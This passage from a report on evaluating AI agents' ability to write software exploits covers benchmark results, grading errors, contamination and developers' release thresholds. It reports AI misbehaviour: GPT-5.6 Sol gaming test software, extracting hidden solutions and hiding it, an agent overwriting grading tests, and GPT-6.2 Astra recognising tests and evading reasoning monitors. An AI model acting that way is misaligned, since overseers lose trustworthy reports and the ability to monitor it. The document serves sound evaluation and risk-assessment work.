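These figures have two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues repeated only the tasks that an agent had already solved, so they would have missed any task that it failed the first time but could have solved on another attempt with the defences on. Chance may also account for some of the drop, because an agent that solves a hard task once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed.

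The drop is still large enough to matter. An assessor estimating how a model would do against a well-maintained server should start from the 5.0% and 2.3% figures. The 17.5% and 13.4% figures are more useful for tracking skill, because they show progress before a model can get past the defences.

### The ExploitBench ladder

Lee and Brumley wanted to know how far an agent gets before it fails, so they score 16 separate abilities, grouped into five tiers. They keep V8's normal defences on. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch, but no proof of concept. Inkwell's attackers were in a similar position on 21 March, except that some patches come with a test that already triggers the flaw.

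A program checks each ability, with no AI judge. It gives the agent's code a new challenge in each of three rounds and awards credit only if the code passes all three. Lee and Brumley reviewed the transcripts and found 429 submissions with fixed values that could not work across rounds, none of which earned credit. The rule can also deny credit to an exploit that works only some of the time, which a patient attacker might still use.

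Each attempt ends after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose this limit so that a model's price and speed would not affect its score. Each model gets three attempts at each flaw and is credited with any ability it shows in at least one of them.

The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which four of the nine models reached each tier.

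| What the agent managed to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Gain control of memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Run its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. The ladder shows that Kimi K2.6 could trigger flaws but do nothing with them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly gained some control but could not escape the sandbox. GPT-5.5 escaped twice, and in one of those cases it took over the program's flow but could not run its own code.

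This matters before a release, because a model that stops at the sandbox may need only one more improvement to produce complete exploits. Partial progress can also be dangerous because, as Wang and colleagues note, a skilled attacker could finish what an agent had started. ExploitGym's pass-or-fail score would not show that risk.

Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have got the weaker models out of the sandbox. Many failed attempts ended with turns left, which supports this view. They also argue that each step up the ladder takes about ten times as many turns as the last, but their figures rise much more slowly. Mythos Preview typically gained control inside the sandbox by turn 60 and started running its own code between turns 110 and 200.

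Testing agents on the ladder can also correct human judgement. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee as saying that he and another specialist had once privately discussed the plan behind one of Mythos Preview's exploits and dismissed it as too complex. The publicly known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost always. An analyst who rates a flaw as too hard to exploit may therefore be assuming a limit that applies to people but no longer to AI agents.

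The top of the ladder is still well short of a complete attack. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compare it to taking control of one browser tab. Lee and Brumley do not test whether the exploit works on a slightly different version of V8 or could avoid detection, and they warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks. Neither benchmark requires the agent to find victims, so both leave out reconnaissance.

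Results from V8 are also hard to generalise to other software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley said his team had measured "a very sophisticated target application" and might not get the same results with a web application. Inkwell is a web application, so its customers would learn more from CVE-Bench.

### Checking the score of 21 to 2

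The Decoder and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. Lee and Brumley's paper gives neither number. It reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws in the standard set-up, and on 16 when the test software sent reminders during the attempt, for example to use up the remaining turns. GPT-5.5 did this on none in either set-up, and on one when it ran inside Codex.

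According to Cheng and colleagues, the 21 counts every flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in either set-up, so it had six attempts at each flaw. They also say that the other model's two successes on the public leaderboard came only with a proprietary agent, but that is still one more success than the paper reports. The fairest comparison is 18 to 0, with both models given three attempts at each flaw under the same conditions.

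The two news reports also wrongly described the software's automatic reminders as human hints. Mythos Preview got fewer complete exploits with the reminders than without them.

Accounts differ on who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied model credits but took no part in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Until this is resolved, it is safer to treat the 18 as Anthropic's own result, checked by outsiders.

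The two accounts of ExploitGym also have a smaller disagreement about prompts. Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical ones, while Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Such a file could have raised that model's score a little.

### Why the gap is so different on the two tests

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 157 to 120 on ExploitGym and by 18 to 0 on ExploitBench. The two papers covered the same models and came out within days of each other, so the difference between the margins must come from the tests.

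Most of the difference between the two benchmarks seems to come from the defences and the choice of software. With the defences on, Mythos Preview's relative lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym grows from 157–120 to 45–21. On the V8 tasks alone, it grows from 38–27 to 17–3. These tasks are the part of ExploitGym that most resembles ExploitBench, and with the defences on, the gap is similar. Across the whole of ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's strength on the kernel partly offsets its weakness on V8.

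The ladder results show the same pattern. Lee and Brumley estimate that a success on ExploitGym's V8 tasks with the defences off roughly corresponds to their third tier, control inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview reached that tier on 35 flaws, and GPT-5.5 reached it on 20 when it used Codex, the same agent it used in ExploitGym. The two models were not far apart at gaining a first foothold in V8, but they were very far apart at getting out of the sandbox.

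The choice of agent matters too. In ExploitBench's standard set-up, every model runs inside the same simple agent, and GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on only 13 flaws. In ExploitGym, it could use Codex. Using the same agent for every model compares the models themselves, while testing them in products like Codex compares the tools an attacker would use.

Even within ExploitBench, the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on which measure is used. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) reports average scores of 9.90 and 9.55 out of 16 for Mythos Preview on the 18 May leaderboard, and The Decoder reports an average of 5.51 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's averages are less than twice GPT-5.5's because both models earn points for the easy tiers.

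The gap between the two models had barely shown on older benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### What one working exploit costs

The average cost of a successful run understates the cost of an exploit because it leaves out the failed runs. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful runs cost $22.99 on average. Its average across all 898 tasks was $34.55, or about $31,000 in total, and it succeeded on 120 of them, so each exploit cost about $259. The same calculation gives about $423 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues do not give costs for Mythos Preview.

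An attacker would pay close to $23 if they could tell in advance which flaws the agent would exploit, and closer to $259 if they had to try them all.

Exploits cost more with the defences on. Mythos Preview's attempts in ExploitBench's standard set-up cost $203.93 each on average. It made three attempts at each of 41 flaws, so the whole test cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. With the automatic reminders, the cost per exploited flaw rises to about $2,300. Both figures are well below the $10,000 Google offers for the first working exploit of a flaw of this kind.

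Individual flaws can cost much less to exploit. Mythos Preview exploited one of the 41 in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43. GPT-5.5's only complete exploit in the paper was for the same flaw, and that run cost $17.80.

A much larger run in October 2026 gives a third figure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents searched the Linux kernel for new flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, against machines with the standard protections on. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. This is close to the ExploitBench figure but covers more work, since the agents also found the flaws and wrote patches. It leaves out the pay of the researchers who review every exploit before OpenAI reports the flaw. The exploits work only for an intruder who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

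All these figures depend on the prices that model developers charge, and those will change.

### Scores since May 2026

Newer models have done much better on both tests. The figures below come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (November 2026).

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
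|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | not given | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | not given | 32.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (tested as Mythos, with fewer safeguards) | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, has the highest ExploitGym score so far, 48.5%. If OpenAI ran all 898 tasks, the model would have solved about 436, far more than the 239 that all the agents together had solved by May. So at least about 200 of the tasks that in May seemed like they might be impossible were only too hard for the agents of the time.

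The test conditions changed, so the rise from 17.5% to 48.5% in six months is not a clean measure of progress. The May agents had two hours per task. OpenAI removed the time limit for Astra and Sol, though it says this made little difference because both are fast. Time limits do matter for some models. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. OpenAI gives no separate score for Astra with ExploitGym's defences on, so the September result cannot replace the 5.0% and 2.3% from May.

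Epoch AI explains that the ExploitBench score it charts from the leaderboard is the average share of the 16 abilities that a model shows, and a model can show many of those without completing an exploit. In May, Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16, or 62%, but fully exploited 44% of the flaws in the standard set-up. If OpenAI used the same measure, Sol's 78.5% does not mean that it fully exploited 78.5% of the flaws. Astra's 100% means that it fully exploited every flaw under either measure, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

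All 41 flaws were public before these models were tested, so OpenAI also built a version from 20 serious V8 flaws dating from June to August 2026. OpenAI scored Astra only on whether it could run its own code, both in V8 and in official releases of Chrome. Astra got 39.0%, while Sol got 5.5%, or 11.5% in runs that hit fewer limits. OpenAI attributes the lower figure to the 300-turn limit. The limit did lower Sol's score, although Lee and Brumley had good reason to doubt that more turns would have helped the May models.

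The new version gives no credit for partial progress, and some of its flaws may not be exploitable at all, so unfamiliar flaws don't fully explain Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0%. The 39.0% is still more useful for judging what Astra could do with a newly disclosed flaw in Chrome. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

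## How test scores mislead

Correcting a grading mistake can change a score by tens of percentage points, even though the model and the vulnerabilities stay the same. This happened to CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web vulnerabilities, within months of its publication in March 2025.

### Successes that never happened

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues set two conditions for trusting a score. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and the grader should record a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular AI agent benchmarks they examined, seven had faulty tasks and seven had graders that could misjudge the result. They also revised CVE-Bench, which several of them had built.

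CVE-Bench's original grader had the flaw that Kang illustrates with the database log, so an agent could pass some tasks without obtaining any data. The team then required agents to retrieve data from a particular place in the database, and success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points.

Another of the eight goals was to make the web server contact a forbidden address. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that address, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves, without touching the web application. After the testers blocked this, success rates fell by up to 10 percentage points.

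*CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that Zhu, Kellermann and Kang noticed the shortcut when an agent running on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept succeeding at one of the more complex tasks. An assessor should suspect a shortcut whenever a weak agent does well on hard tasks. If strong agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and running a known solution on every task exposes the impossible ones.

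Testing an agent that does nothing can also reveal misleading scores. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks because some requests were impossible by design, and the grader counted leaving everything unchanged as the right response for those.

The size of the error in CVE-Bench is less certain than its existence. Fan and colleagues estimated the best scores before and after each correction, using the one-day prompt throughout.

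| Corrected check | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Five attempts, before | Five attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database log | about 29% | about 7% | about 57.5% | about 12.5% |
| Forbidden address | about 8% | about 7% | about 22.5% | about 12.5% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The change to the database check affected nine tasks, or 22.5% of the benchmark, so by itself it could lower an overall score by at most 22.5 points. That could account for the 22-point fall for a single attempt, but not for the fall of 32.5 points or the 45-point fall in the table. The larger figures may cover only part of the benchmark, or they may include chance differences between two sets of runs.

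The corrected scores match the 7% and 12.5% that the original paper reported. This error therefore probably had little effect on the published 12.5%, usually rounded to 13%, and it would be wrong to subtract 32.5 points from that figure.

Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench contains both corrections. It also repairs two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and one that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. Version 2.1 replaces the goal of uploading a file with the harder goal of running code on the server.

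Fan and colleagues then found another mistake in the tasks built on WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The grader compared the site after the attack with a snapshot taken beforehand, but it could take the snapshot before WordPress had finished setting up its database. Changes from WordPress's own setup could then count as a successful attack. Testers can catch this kind of error by running the grader on a target that nobody has attacked.

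Because of these changes, a CVE-Bench score means little without a version number. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 90% of the flaws under the zero-day prompt, but OpenAI used version 1.0 and only 34 of the 40 tasks. Fan and colleagues list the result but do not compare it directly with their own.

### Answers the model may have read

All the CVE-Bench flaws were public by mid-June 2024, some of them with a proof of concept, so descriptions of them may be in the training data of any model trained later. Such a model could draw on those descriptions even when the zero-day prompt leaves them out.

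Since version 2.0, each run of CVE-Bench has begun by generating new secrets for the agent to steal, in case the old ones had entered training data. A model can no longer reproduce the secrets from its training data, but it may still have learned there how to exploit the flaw. An agent with internet access can also look the flaw up, so Fan and colleagues cut their agents off from the internet, except for connections to the model and the grader.

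The usual sign of contamination is a higher success rate on flaws disclosed before the model's training data ended than on later ones. CyberGym found little difference in this comparison, though its samples were small. An assessor can also check how much a description of a flaw helps the model, which should gain little if it already remembers the flaw.

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on CVE-Bench. Running in a simple agent, the model exploited 50% of the flaws without a description of each flaw and 85% with one. The difference suggests that the model had not simply memorised most of the exploits. Memorisation could still have contributed, because a description can also help a model recall text from its training data.

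Testing on newly disclosed flaws is the best remedy, but it takes a lot of work, because someone has to set up each vulnerable program and the flaws soon become old too. OpenAI took this approach when it tested Astra on V8 flaws from the summer of 2026.

### Three scores from the same runs

Agents sometimes try to cheat instead of doing the task. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted solutions it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done.

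METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. It used more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. R&D World gives the three results, which differ only in how METR counted the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
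| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

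Each rule for scoring cheating has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts made the estimate for Sol too uncertain to use, because Sol had cheated on several of the longest tasks, which provide most of the information about a strong model.

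METR's tasks involved ordinary software work, so the numbers don't measure exploitation. Deciding how to count a shortcut is harder in an exploitation test because finding weaknesses in a system is part of the ability being tested. An agent that breaks into the grader has shown an ability that a person deciding whether to release the model would want to know about, even though it has not shown that it can exploit the assigned flaw.

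Scores also depend on whether evaluators count exploits of a real flaw other than the assigned one. On the ExploitGym tasks that Wang and colleagues chose, DoGNAVY-Exploit with GLM-5.2 captured the secret in 110 of 225 cases, but 31 of those captures did not use the assigned flaw. The score is 48.9% if all captures count and 35.1% if only those using the assigned flaw do.

Testers can prevent some shortcuts by keeping the answers and the grading software out of the agent's reach. Zhu, Jin and their colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, without solving anything, by overwriting the tests used to grade its work. If agents still cheat, testers should report how many runs involved cheating and give the score under more than one scoring rule.

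Detecting cheating also depends on what the testers can see. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which outside testers do not always get. Undetected cheating counts as success, and a low reported rate of cheating may only mean that the testers had less to look at.

### Failures that hide an ability

A score can also be too low. CyberGym-E2E showed that a $10 limit can lower an expensive model's score, and time limits have a similar effect. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, DoGNAVY-Exploit solved 39 within eight hours each and the last when given ten hours. If scores are still rising at the limit, the reported figure is a minimum estimate of what the agent can do.

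The software around the model can matter as much as the budget. With CVE-Bench's zero-day prompt, GLM-5.2 exploited 50.0% of the flaws when it ran in a simple agent, 65.0% in a coding agent called OpenCode, and 97.5% in DoGNAVY-Exploit, which runs several agents in parallel. An assessor who used only the simple agent would have reported about half the success rate that the same model reached in DoGNAVY-Exploit. The difference was much smaller with the one-day prompt, where the three scores were 85.0%, 87.5% and 100%.

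Wang and colleagues also ran their system on 40 ExploitGym tasks using the newer GLM-5.3. It solved 30 with the parallel agents and 18 with them switched off.

These comparisons probably favour DoGNAVY-Exploit somewhat, because its builders ran the tests and gave it expert knowledge. Their security experts also picked the ExploitGym tasks, so the success rates on those tasks are not comparable with scores on the whole benchmark. But all three systems tested on CVE-Bench faced the same 40 flaws, and the gap between them is still far too large to ignore. A low score from one simple agent is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot write exploits. Testers should try several agents and report the best result alongside the standard one.

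A model tested with its refusals left on can score almost nothing, as GPT-5.5's blocked runs in ExploitGym showed. Such refusals are easy to spot in the transcripts, where the agent declines the task or stops before its first action. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and one METR calls "railfree", presumably without some of the usual safeguards, so METR could compare the two.

The test software may also break. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, 13 of the 46 problems in one section stopped working because the websites they used had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points. Bulanek (2026), the founder of a security company, claims in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* that some runs were scored as failures because the grader had crashed, though nobody appears to have confirmed this. Testers should record runs in which the test software broke separately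 from failed attacks.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose an agent breaks into a copy of Inkwell in 30% of its runs. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of success in the others, the probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It therefore has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs. In general, an agent with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *n* independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

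An assessor who sees an agent fail all five runs of a test cannot conclude that it is unable to exploit the flaw. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all five runs in about one test out of six, and even one that succeeds 45% of the time will do so in about one test out of twenty.

The formula applies to a single flaw and can give badly wrong results when used with an average over many. Suppose an agent can always exploit three flaws out of ten and never the other seven. Its average is also 30%, but it will have exploited only three whether it makes five attempts at each flaw or five hundred.

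Fan and colleagues' results with Kimi-K2.5 are closer to this second case. The table compares the model's scores under CVE-Bench's one-day prompt with the scores the formula would give if every attempt at every flaw had the same independent chance of success.

| Attempts at each flaw | Actual score | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 34.5% | 70% |
| 16 | 37.5% | 99% |

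The agent kept succeeding on roughly the same flaws and failing on the rest, so its score levelled off with repeated attempts. When this happens, more attempts by the same agent will add little, though a better agent may still succeed. Testers should publish the number of successes on each flaw, because a few reliable exploits and many unreliable ones can produce the same average.

One run may contain many attempts. DoGNAVY-Exploit counts up to eight hours of work by three parallel agents as a single run, so its one-run scores are not comparable with those of an agent that tries one idea at a time.

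Attempts to exploit a real server are rarely independent. A failed attempt may crash the program or alert an administrator, who then installs the patch. But an agent that learns from its mistakes has a better chance on each new try.

An attacker with many possible victims may not need to retry a failed exploit. If an exploit works on 30% of the servers running Inkwell, trying it once on each of a thousand compromises about 300. Retrying it on the rest will compromise many more if the failures were due to chance, but none if those servers' configuration defeats the exploit.

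### Where the failed runs stopped

An end-to-end success rate does not show which part of a task an agent failed. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, using long security tasks with checkpoints. One task was meant to test whether agents could remember and reuse what they had found. The agent had to find a piece of information, complete several other actions and then use the information to reach the goal.

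Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs, but this is not good evidence of a poor memory. In nine of its ten failures, it never found the information it was meant to remember. It succeeded in five of the six runs in which it did find the information.

In the transcripts, the model seemed to confuse two kinds of network service. Shao and colleagues tested this explanation on 92 new versions of the task. In one run of each version, the agent received a hint about which service was which, and in another it received an equally long message with no useful content. Among the 87 pairs of runs with valid results, the agent found the information 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% without it. Its overall success rate rose from 64.4% to 94.3% with the hint.

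A person working with the agent could have given it that hint in seconds. The lower figure therefore better indicates what the agent could do alone, and the higher figure what it could do with an attacker's help at the right moment.

The same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the opposite result. The hint reduced the share of runs in which the model found the information from 98.9% to 79.1%. The newer model also succeeded in only 36.1% of all the runs in which it found the information, compared with 97.6% for the older model. Shao and colleagues could not explain these differences.

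When evaluators reuse the same agent software from one generation of models to the next, instructions that helped an older model may hold back a newer one. The lower score would then look like a lack of ability.

Some tests never exercise the ability they are meant to measure. Another of Shao and colleagues' tasks was designed to show how agents behave when a second attempt gives an unclear result. Most of the 20 runs ended in success, but no agent made a second attempt, so the runs provided no evidence about that behavior.

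Shao and colleagues also counted crashes of their own software separately from the agent's failures. Seven of the 276 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash crashed, and in five of those the agent had received the message without the hint. Counting those five as failures would have lowered the rate without the hint from 65.5% to about 62% and made the hint look more helpful than it was.

### What the test does for the attacker

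Even a correctly graded success may require less than a real attack would. CVE-Bench leaves out reconnaissance and simplifies later steps. If a flaw can be exploited only through another user of the site, the benchmark simulates that user. For one of the goals, it also supplies an ordinary user's username and password. In practice, an attacker would have to deliver the exploit to a real user or obtain the account.

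Each of these choices is reasonable for measuring skill at exploitation, but they make a high score weak evidence of skill at delivery. CVE-Bench also forbids some methods a real attacker might try, such as guessing passwords or attacking other nearby systems, so its scores could understate the danger as well as overstate it.

Its targets also have no defenders to notice hundreds of strange requests, block the agent's address or take the server offline. This could matter, since several of AgentXploit's successful attacks set off firewall rules. A test could include monitoring and report how often the agent succeeded before anyone would have noticed. It could also place the vulnerable server among patched ones, so that the agent would have to work out which to attack.

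Without these additions, the score measures how often an agent can break into an unmonitored server that someone has already found for it. That is useful for judging a model, but it does not measure the chance of a successful attack on Inkwell.

### A checklist for reading a reported score

| Ask | How to use the answer |
|---|---|
| Which version of the benchmark did the testers use, and how many of its tasks? | Do not compare scores from different versions or selections. |
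| Did they run the grader on an untouched target and on a known solution? | If the untouched target passes, scores are too high. If the known solution fails, they are too low. |
| Do weak agents succeed on hard tasks? | Look for a shortcut before crediting the agents with skill. |
| Were the flaws public before the model's training data ended, or could the agent search the internet? | Give more weight to results on newer flaws, tested offline. |
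| How many runs cheated or used a different flaw? | Ask for the score with those runs counted as successes and as failures. |
| Were scores still rising when time or money ran out, and did the testers try more than one agent? | Treat a score from a tight budget or a single simple agent as a minimum. |
| Did refusals and software crashes count as failures? | Ask for them separately, because they say little about ability. |
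| How many attempts did the agent get, and how often did it succeed on each flaw? | Apply the formula for repeated attempts only to a single flaw, never to the average. |
| Where did the failed runs stop? | Check whether one hint from a person would have been enough to continue. |
| Who found the target and delivered the attack, and was anyone watching? | Do not credit the agent with steps that the testers supplied or left out. |

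## Judging an AI system before release

A developer with test scores for a new model still has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. Some developers set thresholds in advance, which define the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or stop work. OpenAI applied its cyber thresholds several times in 2026 and published its reasons, so outsiders can compare its judgements with what happened next.

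### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems whose owners have taken sensible steps to protect them) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter to real attackers.

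A model has Critical capability if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

A model that could turn Inkwell's patch, and those of many other programs, into exploits would be a candidate for High. To reach Critical, it would have to find unknown flaws in software much better protected than Inkwell.

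OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, because someone could steal the model or it could cause harm by itself. "Severe harm" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated below High could therefore still help a criminal break into companies like Inkwell's customers.

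The definitions contain no numbers, so people have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "reasonably hardened" target is. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. It then began planning as though each new model could reach High. The first model it treated this way was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

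OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It tested exploit-finding with professional-level hacking puzzles, automation with its own simulated networks, and consistency with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three tests. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, since none of the tests involved a well-defended target.

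The evidence on consistency was weak. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102 and could easily be due to chance.

The improvement was clearer on the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. However, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of passing. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether an ability can be ruled out, but the results show little about how reliably a model succeeds.

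Results from outside tests were less impressive. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not complete any of the scenarios in its most realistic test, which requires planning and carrying out an attack in several stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described High as "a conservative deployment posture", and the results support that description.

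Treating the model as High on uncertain evidence restricted ordinary users very little. Anyone who logged in could use its cyber abilities by default, though people who often used it for risky work had to verify their identity to keep that access. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also redirected some high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

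Six months later, OpenAI faced the same uncertainty at the higher threshold. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and published no scores. OpenAI tightened the security around Astra, began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it ran as an agent, and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the stricter controls.

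On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. This time it published evidence. Besides the benchmark results, it reported that in expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits for them. In the browser test, opening a file was enough for the attack to run commands on the computer.

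This evidence supports the part of the definition about zero-day exploits. It is weaker on whether Astra could do the same in "many" critical systems, because the announcement describes only browser software and one operating system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes more cautiously that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets did not succeed.

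Both findings could be right if the two companies meant different things by "hardened", or if OpenAI's experts got better performance from the model. Irregular's average success rates for five OpenAI models also show where the improvement came from.

| Type of task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 68% | 100% | 86% | 94% | 100% |
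| Finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 80% | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection and defences | 52% | 53% | 53% | 51% | 52% |

Irregular may have changed its tasks between February and September, and it did not run all the models in the same agent software, so small differences mean little. But the scores in the last row barely change across five models. If the tasks are comparable, Astra was much better than its predecessors at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection. The table also gives no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was an improvement, since GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well on every type of task.

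OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The restrictions applied mainly to its advanced cyber abilities, which at first only a small group of testers could use. Other security workers would get them later through Daybreak Blue. In a test, the ordinary version refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards, including monitors that can stop a task, were supposed to catch the rest.

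OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Outsiders have much less evidence about that judgement than about the model's abilities. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, when a Critical rating was still only a possibility, OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest. OpenAI did not state in either of its announcements how well the safeguards must perform to meet that standard.

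*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November finding that both of its GPT-6.2 models also meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and this weakens one of the safeguards that the company had introduced for Astra.

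### Anthropic's restrictions on access

Anthropic has relied heavily on limiting who can use its strongest cyber models. It never made Mythos Preview generally available. It announced the model in April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI developers and other companies. Opus 5 was available to more people, and Anthropic avoided training it directly on offensive tasks.

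Holding a model back relies less on refusals and monitors, because most attackers can't use the model at all. It also keeps the model from most defenders. OpenAI instead sold Astra widely and restricted some of its uses. The two approaches may be converging, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also has a Mythos version with fewer safeguards.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Both companies have a commercial interest in the ratings they give their own models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides a check by testing models from several developers on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks.

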